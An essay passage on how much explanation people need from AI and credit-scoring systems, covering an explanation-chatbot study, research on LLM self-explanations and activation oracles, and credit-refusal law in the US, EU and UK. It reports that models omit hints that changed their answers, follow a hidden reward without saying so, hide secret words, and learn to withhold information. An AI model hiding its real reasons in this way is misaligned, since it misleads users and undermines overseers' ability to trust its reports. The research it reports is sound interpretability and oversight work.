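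As in SimXAI, a language model handles the conversation and ordinary programs calculate the results. Xuan and colleagues wrote an entry for each method covering its purpose, how it works and what people can't conclude from it, including mistakes from the interviews, so the language model doesn't have to work out each explanation's limits itself. The Navigator is therefore best prepared for misreadings that somebody has already noticed.

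### The test with 316 people

In the online study, each person saw either feature importance charts or ICE curves. For each type, one group received only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. A second group could ask a chatbot questions. When a question went beyond the explanation's limits, the chatbot stated those limits but didn't offer another explanation. A third group used the full Navigator. The six groups had 51 to 54 people each.

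After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation contained the answer to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | Explanation only | Limits stated | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance: correct when the chart held the answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
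| Feature importance: correct when it didn't | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves: correct when they didn't hold the answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Average time for the study, in minutes | 10.1 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

The instructions had told everyone to judge whether the chart gave them enough information. With feature importance, people who had only the explanation still recognised a gap only about as often as if they had picked answers at random, and with ICE curves they did worse than that.

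Stating the limits improved accuracy, and adding the right explanation improved it by another 16 percentage points for feature importance and 26 for ICE curves. Both of these further gains were statistically significant. The full Navigator also improved accuracy when the explanation did contain the answer, by 13.4 points over the explanation alone for ICE curves, so people hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything.

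Some of the gain over the explanation alone may have come from coaching. The instructions asked both chatbot groups to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and suggested questions to ask. One suggested question, whether the chart showed the most important factors for this applicant or for everyone, was close to a question in the final test. Both chatbot groups saw the same suggestions, so the comparison between them is fairer.

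The online study had no group with an ordinary chatbot that gave the right explanation without mentioning its limits, so the claim that stating the limits is necessary rests on the nine interviews. The test also measured whether people could tell what an explanation showed, but didn't ask them to make a decision with it. Someone in Nadia's position might learn that a chart doesn't show what she should change and still choose the wrong thing to change.

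The study also does not show that people would start the conversation themselves. Participants had to ask at least five questions about each practice applicant, or ten in all. They averaged 11.4 in one chatbot group and 12.1 in the other, little more than the study required. More than three quarters of their questions went beyond the explanation on the screen, but the suggested questions had encouraged this.

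### The cost of saying what is missing

A statement of limits is extra information, and a complete one would be very long. The feature importance chart doesn't show what would happen if a factor changed, whether the same factors matter for other people, or how the factors interact. Someone who had to read all this before seeing the reasons for a refusal might give up. Xuan and colleagues therefore have the Navigator state only the limit that keeps the chart from answering the user's question. This follows both halves of Grice's maxim, since the user learns what the question requires and no more.

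Even then, stating limits can make an explanation look worse. Among people who saw feature importance charts, those who were told only about the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than those without a chatbot did, although both groups saw the same charts. People who had the full Navigator gave a significantly higher rating than those who were told only about the limits. The lower rating for the limits alone may be a sign that the warning worked, because a person who feels that something is missing has a reason to ask. A company that cares about satisfaction scores might still be tempted to leave the limits out.

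The Navigator also waits for a question, which people may not ask if they do not know what was left out. If Nadia reads her chart as advice and acts on it without asking anything, the Navigator cannot correct her. A bank could address the most common misreading by printing one line under every chart, such as "This does not show what would happen if you changed something." The group without a chatbot had a note about what the explanation showed, but no such warning. Adding a group that gets the warning but no chatbot would show how much of the Navigator's benefit depends on conversation.

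## Language models that explain their own answers

Anyone at Nadia's bank can check an explanation against the scoring model's table of points. If the bank replaced that model with a language model that read her application and made the decision itself, the new model could give her one reason or ten pages of them and reply to any question she typed. But the explanation would be more text from the same system, with no table to check it against. SimXAI's language model differs because it reports results that separate functions have computed.

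### Predicting the next answer

A sound explanation should help people predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used yes/no questions whose answers depend on unstated facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Three language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, none of them new by then) answered the questions and explained their answers. A judge then saw the question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicted how the model would answer the changed version. Judges did this first without the explanation and then with it. The accuracy gain is:

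gain = share predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it

Hong and Roth changed each question in seven ways. For three of these, a language model simply wrote a follow-up question. They based the other four on Grice's maxims:

| Change | Maxims | Original question | Changed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse an assumption | quality, relation | Did the king of France visit Berlin? | If France had a president instead of a king, would the president visit Berlin? |
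| Swap a key word | relation, quantity | Could a cheetah outrun a car? | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? |
| Strengthen or weaken a quantity word | quantity | Do all birds fly? | Do some birds fly? |
| Add context | relation, manner | Is this animal a good pet? | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? |

The maxims shaped the test questions but not the explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations that follow the maxim of quantity work better. It compares explanations in which the model reasoned step by step before answering with those in which it answered first and then justified the answer. Two language models, one of them again GPT-3.5, acted as judges, and the table gives their average gains.

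| Explanation | Weaker judge (GPT-3.5) | Stronger judge (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.302 | 0.149 |
| Short reasons after the answer | 0.315 | 0.156 |

The full reasoning was no more useful than the after-the-fact reasons. The stronger judge gained less because it already predicted well without help. It gained almost nothing on GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to questions with added context, probably because those questions already contained facts that the explanation would have supplied.

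These gains look larger than they are because Hong and Roth counted it as a wrong prediction when a judge declined to guess. When the weaker judge predicted GPT-4's answers to questions with a reversed assumption, step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy from 34 to 64.5 per cent. But the share of questions it attempted also rose, from 41 to 76 per cent, while its accuracy on those questions rose only slightly, from 83 to 84 per cent. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, it would have been right about 64 per cent of the time without the reasoning and 76 per cent with it, a gain of about 13 points instead of 31.

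The 28 student volunteers who acted as judges had to guess every time. They predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4 per cent of the time without explanations and 63.4 per cent with them. With 100 questions for each kind of change, that gain could easily be luck. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but they had already seen the same questions without explanations, so familiarity may account for some of the rise.

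The language models were also poor stand-ins for people. On the questions both answered, their predictions matched the students' only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The students' notes suggest that an explanation worked well when it stated a rule that also applied to the changed question. One student read that a programme provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch. Explanations seemed to help less when the new question changed a condition they hadn't covered. Another student, given a question about whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800, wrote that the explanation depended on "if all conditions align", but one of the conditions had changed. That student needed to ask a follow-up question, which the study didn't allow.

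Some explanations made predictions worse. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a student inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give the comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

### Length, confidence and product settings

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. People read a language model's answers to test questions and judged how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident, but didn't make the answers more accurate or help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If the bank's language model had refused Nadia by mistake, a longer justification might make her less likely to challenge the refusal.

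Developers may have trained models to be wordy without intending to. *Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) traces the habit to a common training method, in which developers build a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly with it. The second model makes some errors in predicting people's preferences, and too much training on its scores exaggerates them. If it slightly overrates answers that sound expert, the language model learns to pad its answers.

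Miehling and colleagues keep both parts of Grice's maxim of quantity for AI systems. They add that judging how much information is enough requires looking at the conversation so far, because people reveal what they need over several turns.

Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the Gricean Maxims to a Human-LLM Interaction Cycle*, asked ten people what the maxims should mean for language models. In four workshops, communication experts, designers and frequent users reviewed real conversations with chatbots and produced 102 design ideas. For quantity, the participants wanted a summary first, more detail as needed, and precise control over how much they got. This is progressive disclosure again, and the workshops are evidence that experienced users like the idea, though the researchers did not test whether it helped them understand the answers.

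Products already offered some of this control. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave developers a "verbosity" setting with three levels. It also showed summaries of the model's reasoning in place of the full text, as Anthropic did for its Claude 4 models. A length setting applies the maxim only roughly, because someone chooses it before knowing what the user will ask. The right length for an answer to "Was I refused?" is too short for "What should I change?" A summary also can't supply a reason that was missing from the full text.

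### Asking the same model again

If Nadia asked the bank's language model what else had counted against her, it would almost certainly answer. It would write its answer as it writes everything else, by continuing the conversation plausibly, and nothing in this process requires it to check what caused the refusal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, which explains addition well but is a false account of what the model did.

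Someone who believed it would still predict the model's sums correctly, since both methods give the same totals. A test like Hong and Roth's therefore can't show whether an explanation is true of the model, and they don't claim that it can. A false explanation that predicts the model's decisions may be enough for Nadia if she only wants to know whether it would accept a smaller loan, but a regulator who wants to know whether the model used her postcode needs a true one.

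Models also leave out reasons for their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so about 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was, on average, longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness.

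More recent models do this too. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. The model always gave one, but when its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. In another case, the model had to do a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without telling the user that the tool had returned a different number.

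A follow-up question might bring out the missing reason, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with relying on one. They wanted to know whether, while writing, a model had suspected that it was being tested. A model asked afterwards can reread the whole conversation and connect clues it hadn't connected at the time, so it may report a suspicion it has only just formed as one it had while writing. The method also depends on the model answering honestly.

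### Questions put to the activations

An alternative is to get the answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer ordinary questions about them. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, called the target, with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a row of placeholders followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At an early stage of the oracle's processing, a program adds the target's activations at the placeholders:

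h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder, v is the activation from the target, and ‖ ‖ means length. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as h, so that neither outweighs the other.

The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone to take. In others, it answered yes/no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) just before or after the part of the text the activations came from. Examples of the third kind need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

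For the main tests, Karvonen and colleagues used target models that other researchers had trained to hide information. Each of 20 models gave hints about one word, such as "moon", without using it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a test with hidden instructions, it scored 59 per cent against 52. It did worse with facts about invented people that the researchers had trained into a model. Oracles for three openly available models correctly answered about 14 per cent of questions about these facts, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 per cent.

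These results are impressive for a method that needs only a single question, but the oracle still gets the secret word wrong four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues point out that they didn't train it to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little evidence.

An obvious follow-up is "How certain are you?" Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked four oracles this question in the secret word game, with 6,000 trials each. They compared the number the oracle wrote with a second measure of confidence, how often it gave the same word when they asked the original question 20 times. The last two rows of the table show how often a correct answer got a higher confidence than an incorrect one, where chance would be 50 per cent.

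| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when answering freely | 41% | 23% | 22% | 43% |
| Correct when choosing from 20 words | 65% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| Confidence the oracle writes | 52% | 40% | 50% | 53% |
| Agreement over 20 answers | 83% | 85% | 72% | 89% |

The oracles' written confidence was useless for judging whether their answers were correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" nearly every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle tended to be more confident when it was wrong. An oracle can therefore be able to answer a type of question without answering it truthfully. Repeating the question was a far better check, because an invented answer is more likely to change between attempts.

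The oracles also did better when they chose from a list of 20 words. When they answered freely, they often wrote something generic such as "secret" or "password", which the list ruled out. A contrastive question such as "Was it the debts rather than the late payment?" similarly leaves less room for a vague reply than "Why?" But someone looking for a hidden reason usually can't list the possibilities in advance.

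Other tests have been less encouraging. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found that oracles were often too vague to be proven wrong, and gave confident but made-up answers when pushed to be specific. A design that starts with a short answer and adds detail on request would push them in the same way. Many apparent successes also had a simpler explanation. An oracle can use the activations to reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, as any reader could, without detecting anything about how the target reached its answer. The secret word game avoids this problem because the word never appears in the text.

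Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blame some of the vagueness and invention on the training questions. Many were about details that the activations probably didn't contain, which taught the oracle to guess. They wrote new questions about what the target would go on to think, and the retrained oracle was more specific and invented less, though it still invented details frequently. They also tried keeping an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed. In the secret word game, this raised accuracy from 47 to 94 per cent but left an answer in only 19 per cent of cases. Withholding the other answers is arguably what Grice's maxim of quality requires of a speaker who lacks evidence.

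An oracle's silence can also mislead users into thinking there is nothing to find. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that were each hiding a word. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle found the hidden word 94 per cent of the time, oracles trained on models hiding a different word found it 71 per cent of the time, and the oracle trained on a model hiding that same word found it only 35 per cent of the time. (These scores are higher than in the other studies partly because the models had trained only on the word game.) The researchers could still detect the word inside this last oracle, so it had learned to leave out something it had the information to report.

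### Descriptions without a question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method that starts without any question. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the target. The first turns an activation h into a written description z. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error between the original and the rebuilt version:

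L = average of ‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

The second part can rebuild the activation only if the description contains information about it. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

The formula does not require each sentence to be true, and the descriptions contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

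The researchers then trained some of these models to answer questions, as activation oracles do. Rewording a question could shift the scores by ten percentage points. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one model gave the irrelevant answer that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in people's minds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found these inventions harder to spot than those in the unprompted descriptions, because a model can build an invention around the question's topic. If Nadia asked whether her late payment had counted, a system could make up a convincing yes from the question alone. An unprompted description that mentioned the late payment would be better evidence.

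Unprompted descriptions can also reveal things nobody would have thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. They doubt that any question they could have asked an oracle would have led them to these examples.

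Researchers have since tried to reduce the false claims. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first rebuild the source text from an activation and then have a separate model answer questions about it, so a user can read the rebuilt text and see what the answer is based on. Their method recovered the gist of texts up to 17 percentage points better than the strongest alternative, and details up to 9 points better. It suits questions about what a model has read, but earlier oracles also rebuilt the text, which made them look better than they were at explaining why a model answered as it did. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims and extended the autoencoders to use activations from several layers and positions. They also found that extended training can make the descriptions worse for some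 auditing tasks, including catching a model that has silently made something up.

Nadia couldn't use any of these methods, because they require access to the model's activations. A bank that rents its language model from another company might not have that access either. For now, she would have to rely on what the model writes about itself. She could ask the same question several times in fresh conversations, as the researchers did, and distrust any reason that changes. But a reason that stays the same could still be false, since a model may give the same invented account every time.

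## How many reasons the law requires: credit refusals and automated decisions

If Nadia lives in the United States, her bank must be able to give reasons for refusing her, whatever kind of model it uses. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and a federal rule, Regulation B, sets out what lenders must tell the people they turn down. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* says these notices are meant to make lending decisions transparent and help protect applicants against discrimination.

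The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender's reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. The bank can't simply tell Nadia that she fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach the required score. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but an official comment published with it says that "more than four reasons is not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

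That comment resembles the second half of Grice's maxim, the rule against saying too much. Another comment resembles the first half, the rule to say enough, because it forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason. Lenders are therefore advised, but not required, to give no more than four reasons. The comments cite no research for that number.

Each reason can be very short. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's time there was too short, and need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But the reason must be the real one. If the age of Nadia's car lowered her score, the bank has to name it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

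### A letter with no reasons in it

A lender can also send a refusal without reasons, as long as it tells the applicant they can ask for them. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters for both options. Form C-3 lists four reasons, and Form C-5 gives only the decision and the contact details of someone who will supply the reasons.

The bank has 30 days to notify Nadia of its decision after she completes her application. She then has 60 days to ask for reasons, and the bank has another 30 to provide them. If both used all the time allowed, she would learn the reasons for her refusal 120 days after completing her application.

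This is progressive disclosure in which the first step gives no reasons. Nadia can't take it to mean that only her debts mattered, as she might with a letter that mentions nothing else. The beer classifier also gave its verdict without a reason, and its users nearly always asked why, but they could ask by typing into a chat and got an answer at once.

Regulation B gives Nadia a right to the specific reasons, but no right to ask how much each one counted, what would have changed the result, or why her brother got a loan.

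Form C-3 does answer part of the contrastive question. It gives four reasons why the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants". It also explains in two sentences that the lender gives points to each item of information, based on how earlier customers repaid. In the music recommender study, a similar overview of the process seemed to be one of the more useful things people received.

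### Turning points into reasons

To choose the reasons, a lender that uses a scoring system can calculate a shortfall for each factor:

shortfall = average points that a comparison group gets for the factor − the applicant's points for it

The lender then lists the factors with the largest shortfalls. Under the official comments, it may measure these shortfalls against all applicants or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

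Nadia scored 570 and needed 600. Suppose five of the thirty-six inputs outside her four reasons concern her recent applications for credit, such as how many she made in the past month and the past year, and each lowered her score by 4 points. The table compares her with both groups, using invented figures for the applicants who barely passed.

| Input | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants who barely passed |
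|---|---|---|
| Debts | −40 | −15 |
| Late payment | −25 | −20 |
| New job | −10 | −8 |
| Short credit history | −5 | −1 |
| Five inputs about recent applications | −4 each | −4 each |
| Other thirty-one inputs together | +40 | +34 |
| Total | −60 | −30 |

Under the first comparison, the bank would list her debts, late payment, new job and short history. In the CFPB's sample checklist, these are "excessive obligations in relation to income", "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", "length of employment" and "limited credit experience". Under the second, the bank would list the late payment first and replace the short history with one of the inputs about recent applications. It could lawfully give either list to explain the same refusal.

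Neither list would include the points, so Nadia wouldn't learn that her debts lowered her score eight times as much as her short history did, or that the debts were the only item that would have changed the outcome by itself. With average debts she would have scored 610 and got the loan, but with an average payment record she would have scored only 595. She also wouldn't learn that $4,000 less debt would have been enough.

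She lost 20 points in total on the five inputs about recent applications. Counted as one reason, they would rank third in the first list and tie with the late payment for first place in the second, but none of them makes the first list on its own. The official comments don't address whether a lender should group related inputs, a question that matters more when a model has thousands of inputs.

Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to also disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or up to five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The extra place keeps inquiries from pushing out another factor. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* states that the list for the credit score can't replace the reasons for the refusal, so Nadia could receive two different lists in one letter.

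The subtraction is exact for a model that adds up points, but a neural network has no separate points for each factor. The lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a feature importance method, and these methods often disagree. It is hard to say which results would be "substantially similar" without a table of points to compare them with.

### Whether a short list can hide the decisive reason

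Critics of a limit on the number of reasons can argue that a lender may leave out the decisive one. The trade site BankersOnline advises lenders to tell applicants about every weakness that caused the refusal, "up to four", because applicants will assume that anything unmentioned wasn't a weakness. This is the implicature that Grice described, and applicants would draw it about an omitted fifth weakness too.

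The lender ranks the factors by size, so any factor it omits should have counted for less than those it lists. If the fifth factor was still a principal reason, the lender must include it. This ranking works for Nadia, because her debts come first or second whichever comparison the bank uses.

It works much less well when no factor stands out. Imagine another applicant who scored 570, but lost 4 points on each of twenty inputs and gained 20 on the rest. Four reasons would account for only 16 of the 80 points lost. If the applicant fixed all four, the new score would be 586, and the bank would refuse again. There was no decisive reason for the letter to leave out, but the applicant would naturally think the four listed had decided the outcome. The bank could prevent this by adding a line such as "sixteen other factors each lowered your score by about as much", though Regulation B doesn't require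 it.

Nadia has the opposite problem. The decisive reason is on her list, but nothing distinguishes it from the others. She might reasonably spend a year building her credit history, which would gain her 5 points.

Colorado will require a different amount of information. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027 the state's banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. Nadia would then see all forty inputs. This would help her catch a late payment that was really someone else's, which a list of reasons might not reveal if the error was small, but it wouldn't necessarily help her see which inputs mattered.

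### What is left of the guidance on AI

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI, and neither is still in force. Under the first, lenders could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). The second, released in September 2023 and later published in the official register (CFPB, 2024), addressed whether lenders using AI could rely on the sample checklist when its reasons didn't accurately describe the real ones. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) summarised the bureau's position, that the notice requirements apply equally to "black-box" models, and criticised its "overt suspicion" of AI.

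On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other documents. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" in its Federal Register notice (2025), but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new circular from May 2026 that restores much of the same advice. Liput runs a company that sells risk management to lenders, and nothing from the bureau seems to confirm that the circular exists.

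Despite the withdrawal, the official comments on the sample forms still warn that a lender doesn't comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". A lender that considers only references from banks, for example, must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". This requirement applies to any model and answers much of the second circular's question. The bureau amended Regulation B in July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notices, and the comment about four reasons is still there.

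In the same notice, the bureau also announced that it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require. Applicants can still sue, and NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how their lawyers can keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European law has no equivalent of the four reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but for years it was unclear how much information this required. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began with a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

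An Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score showed that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets excused it from telling her more.

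An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because they thought she had received enough information. A second court then asked an expert what CK needed. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let CK check this, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule over a whole year.

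On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice set a different standard, requiring the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a form that is concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise or intelligible enough. But a company must still explain a complex system, and people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used.

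The judges based this standard on the purpose of the explanation. People have a right to contest an automated decision, and they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Under Grice's rule, too, the right amount of information depends on the purpose of the exchange. The judges also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the law use words for "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish stress importance. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other.

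They also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. For Nadia, the bank could describe its points system in a sentence, name the data it used, and add that she would have got the loan with $4,000 less debt. She would then know what to change, though not necessarily which factor had counted most against her.

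A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the applicant may see. This solves a problem that Grice's maxim doesn't address, which is that a speaker may have a reason to say less than the listener needs. It also lets the regulator or court check whether the short explanation is sound.

### Article 86 and its uncertain start

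The GDPR right concerns decisions made entirely by machine. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes.

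The starting date has become less clear. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the AI Act still generally applies from 2 August 2026 and that the Omnibus postpones only certain obligations and types of system. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the kind of high-risk systems that score borrowers.

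Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems, so on one reading it has applied since August 2026. On another reading, a refused borrower can't use it until December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the requirements for them don't apply yet. A borrower would be safer counting on the later date.

### Layers in the British guidance

The United Kingdom has published the most direct official version of a short answer with more behind it. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute issued in 2020, divides explanations into six types:

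| Type | What Nadia could learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the bank refused her |
| Responsibility | Who manages the system, and whom she can ask for a human review |
| Data | Which information about her the bank used, and where it came from |
| Fairness | What the bank did to avoid biased decisions |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is |
| Impact | How the bank considered the system's effects on applicants |

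The guidance recommends first giving the types that matter most in the circumstances. The others go in a second layer, for example behind a link or in an expanding section, so that people don't face everything at once. The list is broader than Regulation B's, which covers only the first type and a little of the third. But it has no separate type for "what would have changed the result?", so a bank would have to answer that question as part of the rationale.

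The guidance has never been binding, and the ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. Its case for layered explanations also rests mostly on common sense. Explanations that revealed detail in steps didn't reliably reduce people's effort when researchers tested them.

### Who has to ask

All of these rules divide the work between the organisation and the person, in different places:

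| Rule | What the organisation provides unasked | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Specific reasons, or a notice of the right to them | If the letter has no reasons, ask within 60 days |
| GDPR | The fact that a machine decides, and meaningful information about its logic | Ask for an explanation of their own result |
| AI Act | The fact that a high-risk system is involved | Ask for the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
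| UK guidance | The most important types of explanation | Open the second layer |

Regulation B lets the lender choose which version to send, so a lender that wanted fewer awkward conversations could send the letter without reasons and rely on people not to reply. The GDPR requires organisations to give more information unasked, but they give it when they collect the data or soon afterwards, so it often can't explain a later refusal. The AI Act's duty to tell people that a system is involved now also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Without that notice, a borrower might not know there was a system to ask about.

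There is little direct evidence on whether people understand refusal notices or act on them. A list of reasons is essentially a feature importance chart without the numbers, and the people who misread such charts in the Explanation Navigator study would probably have done no better without the numbers. BankersOnline's warning about unmentioned weaknesses also suggests that people may misunderstand refusal notices, but it is a practitioner's advice, not a study.

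CK's case shows how much time and effort a follow-up question can take. More than five years passed between her first victory in court and the ruling in Luxembourg, which still left the court in Vienna to decide what she would receive. Few people would go that far over €10 a month. For ordinary refusals, lenders that send the letter without reasons could count how many applicants write back within the 60 days. That count would be better evidence than a laboratory study for whether people ask when told they can.
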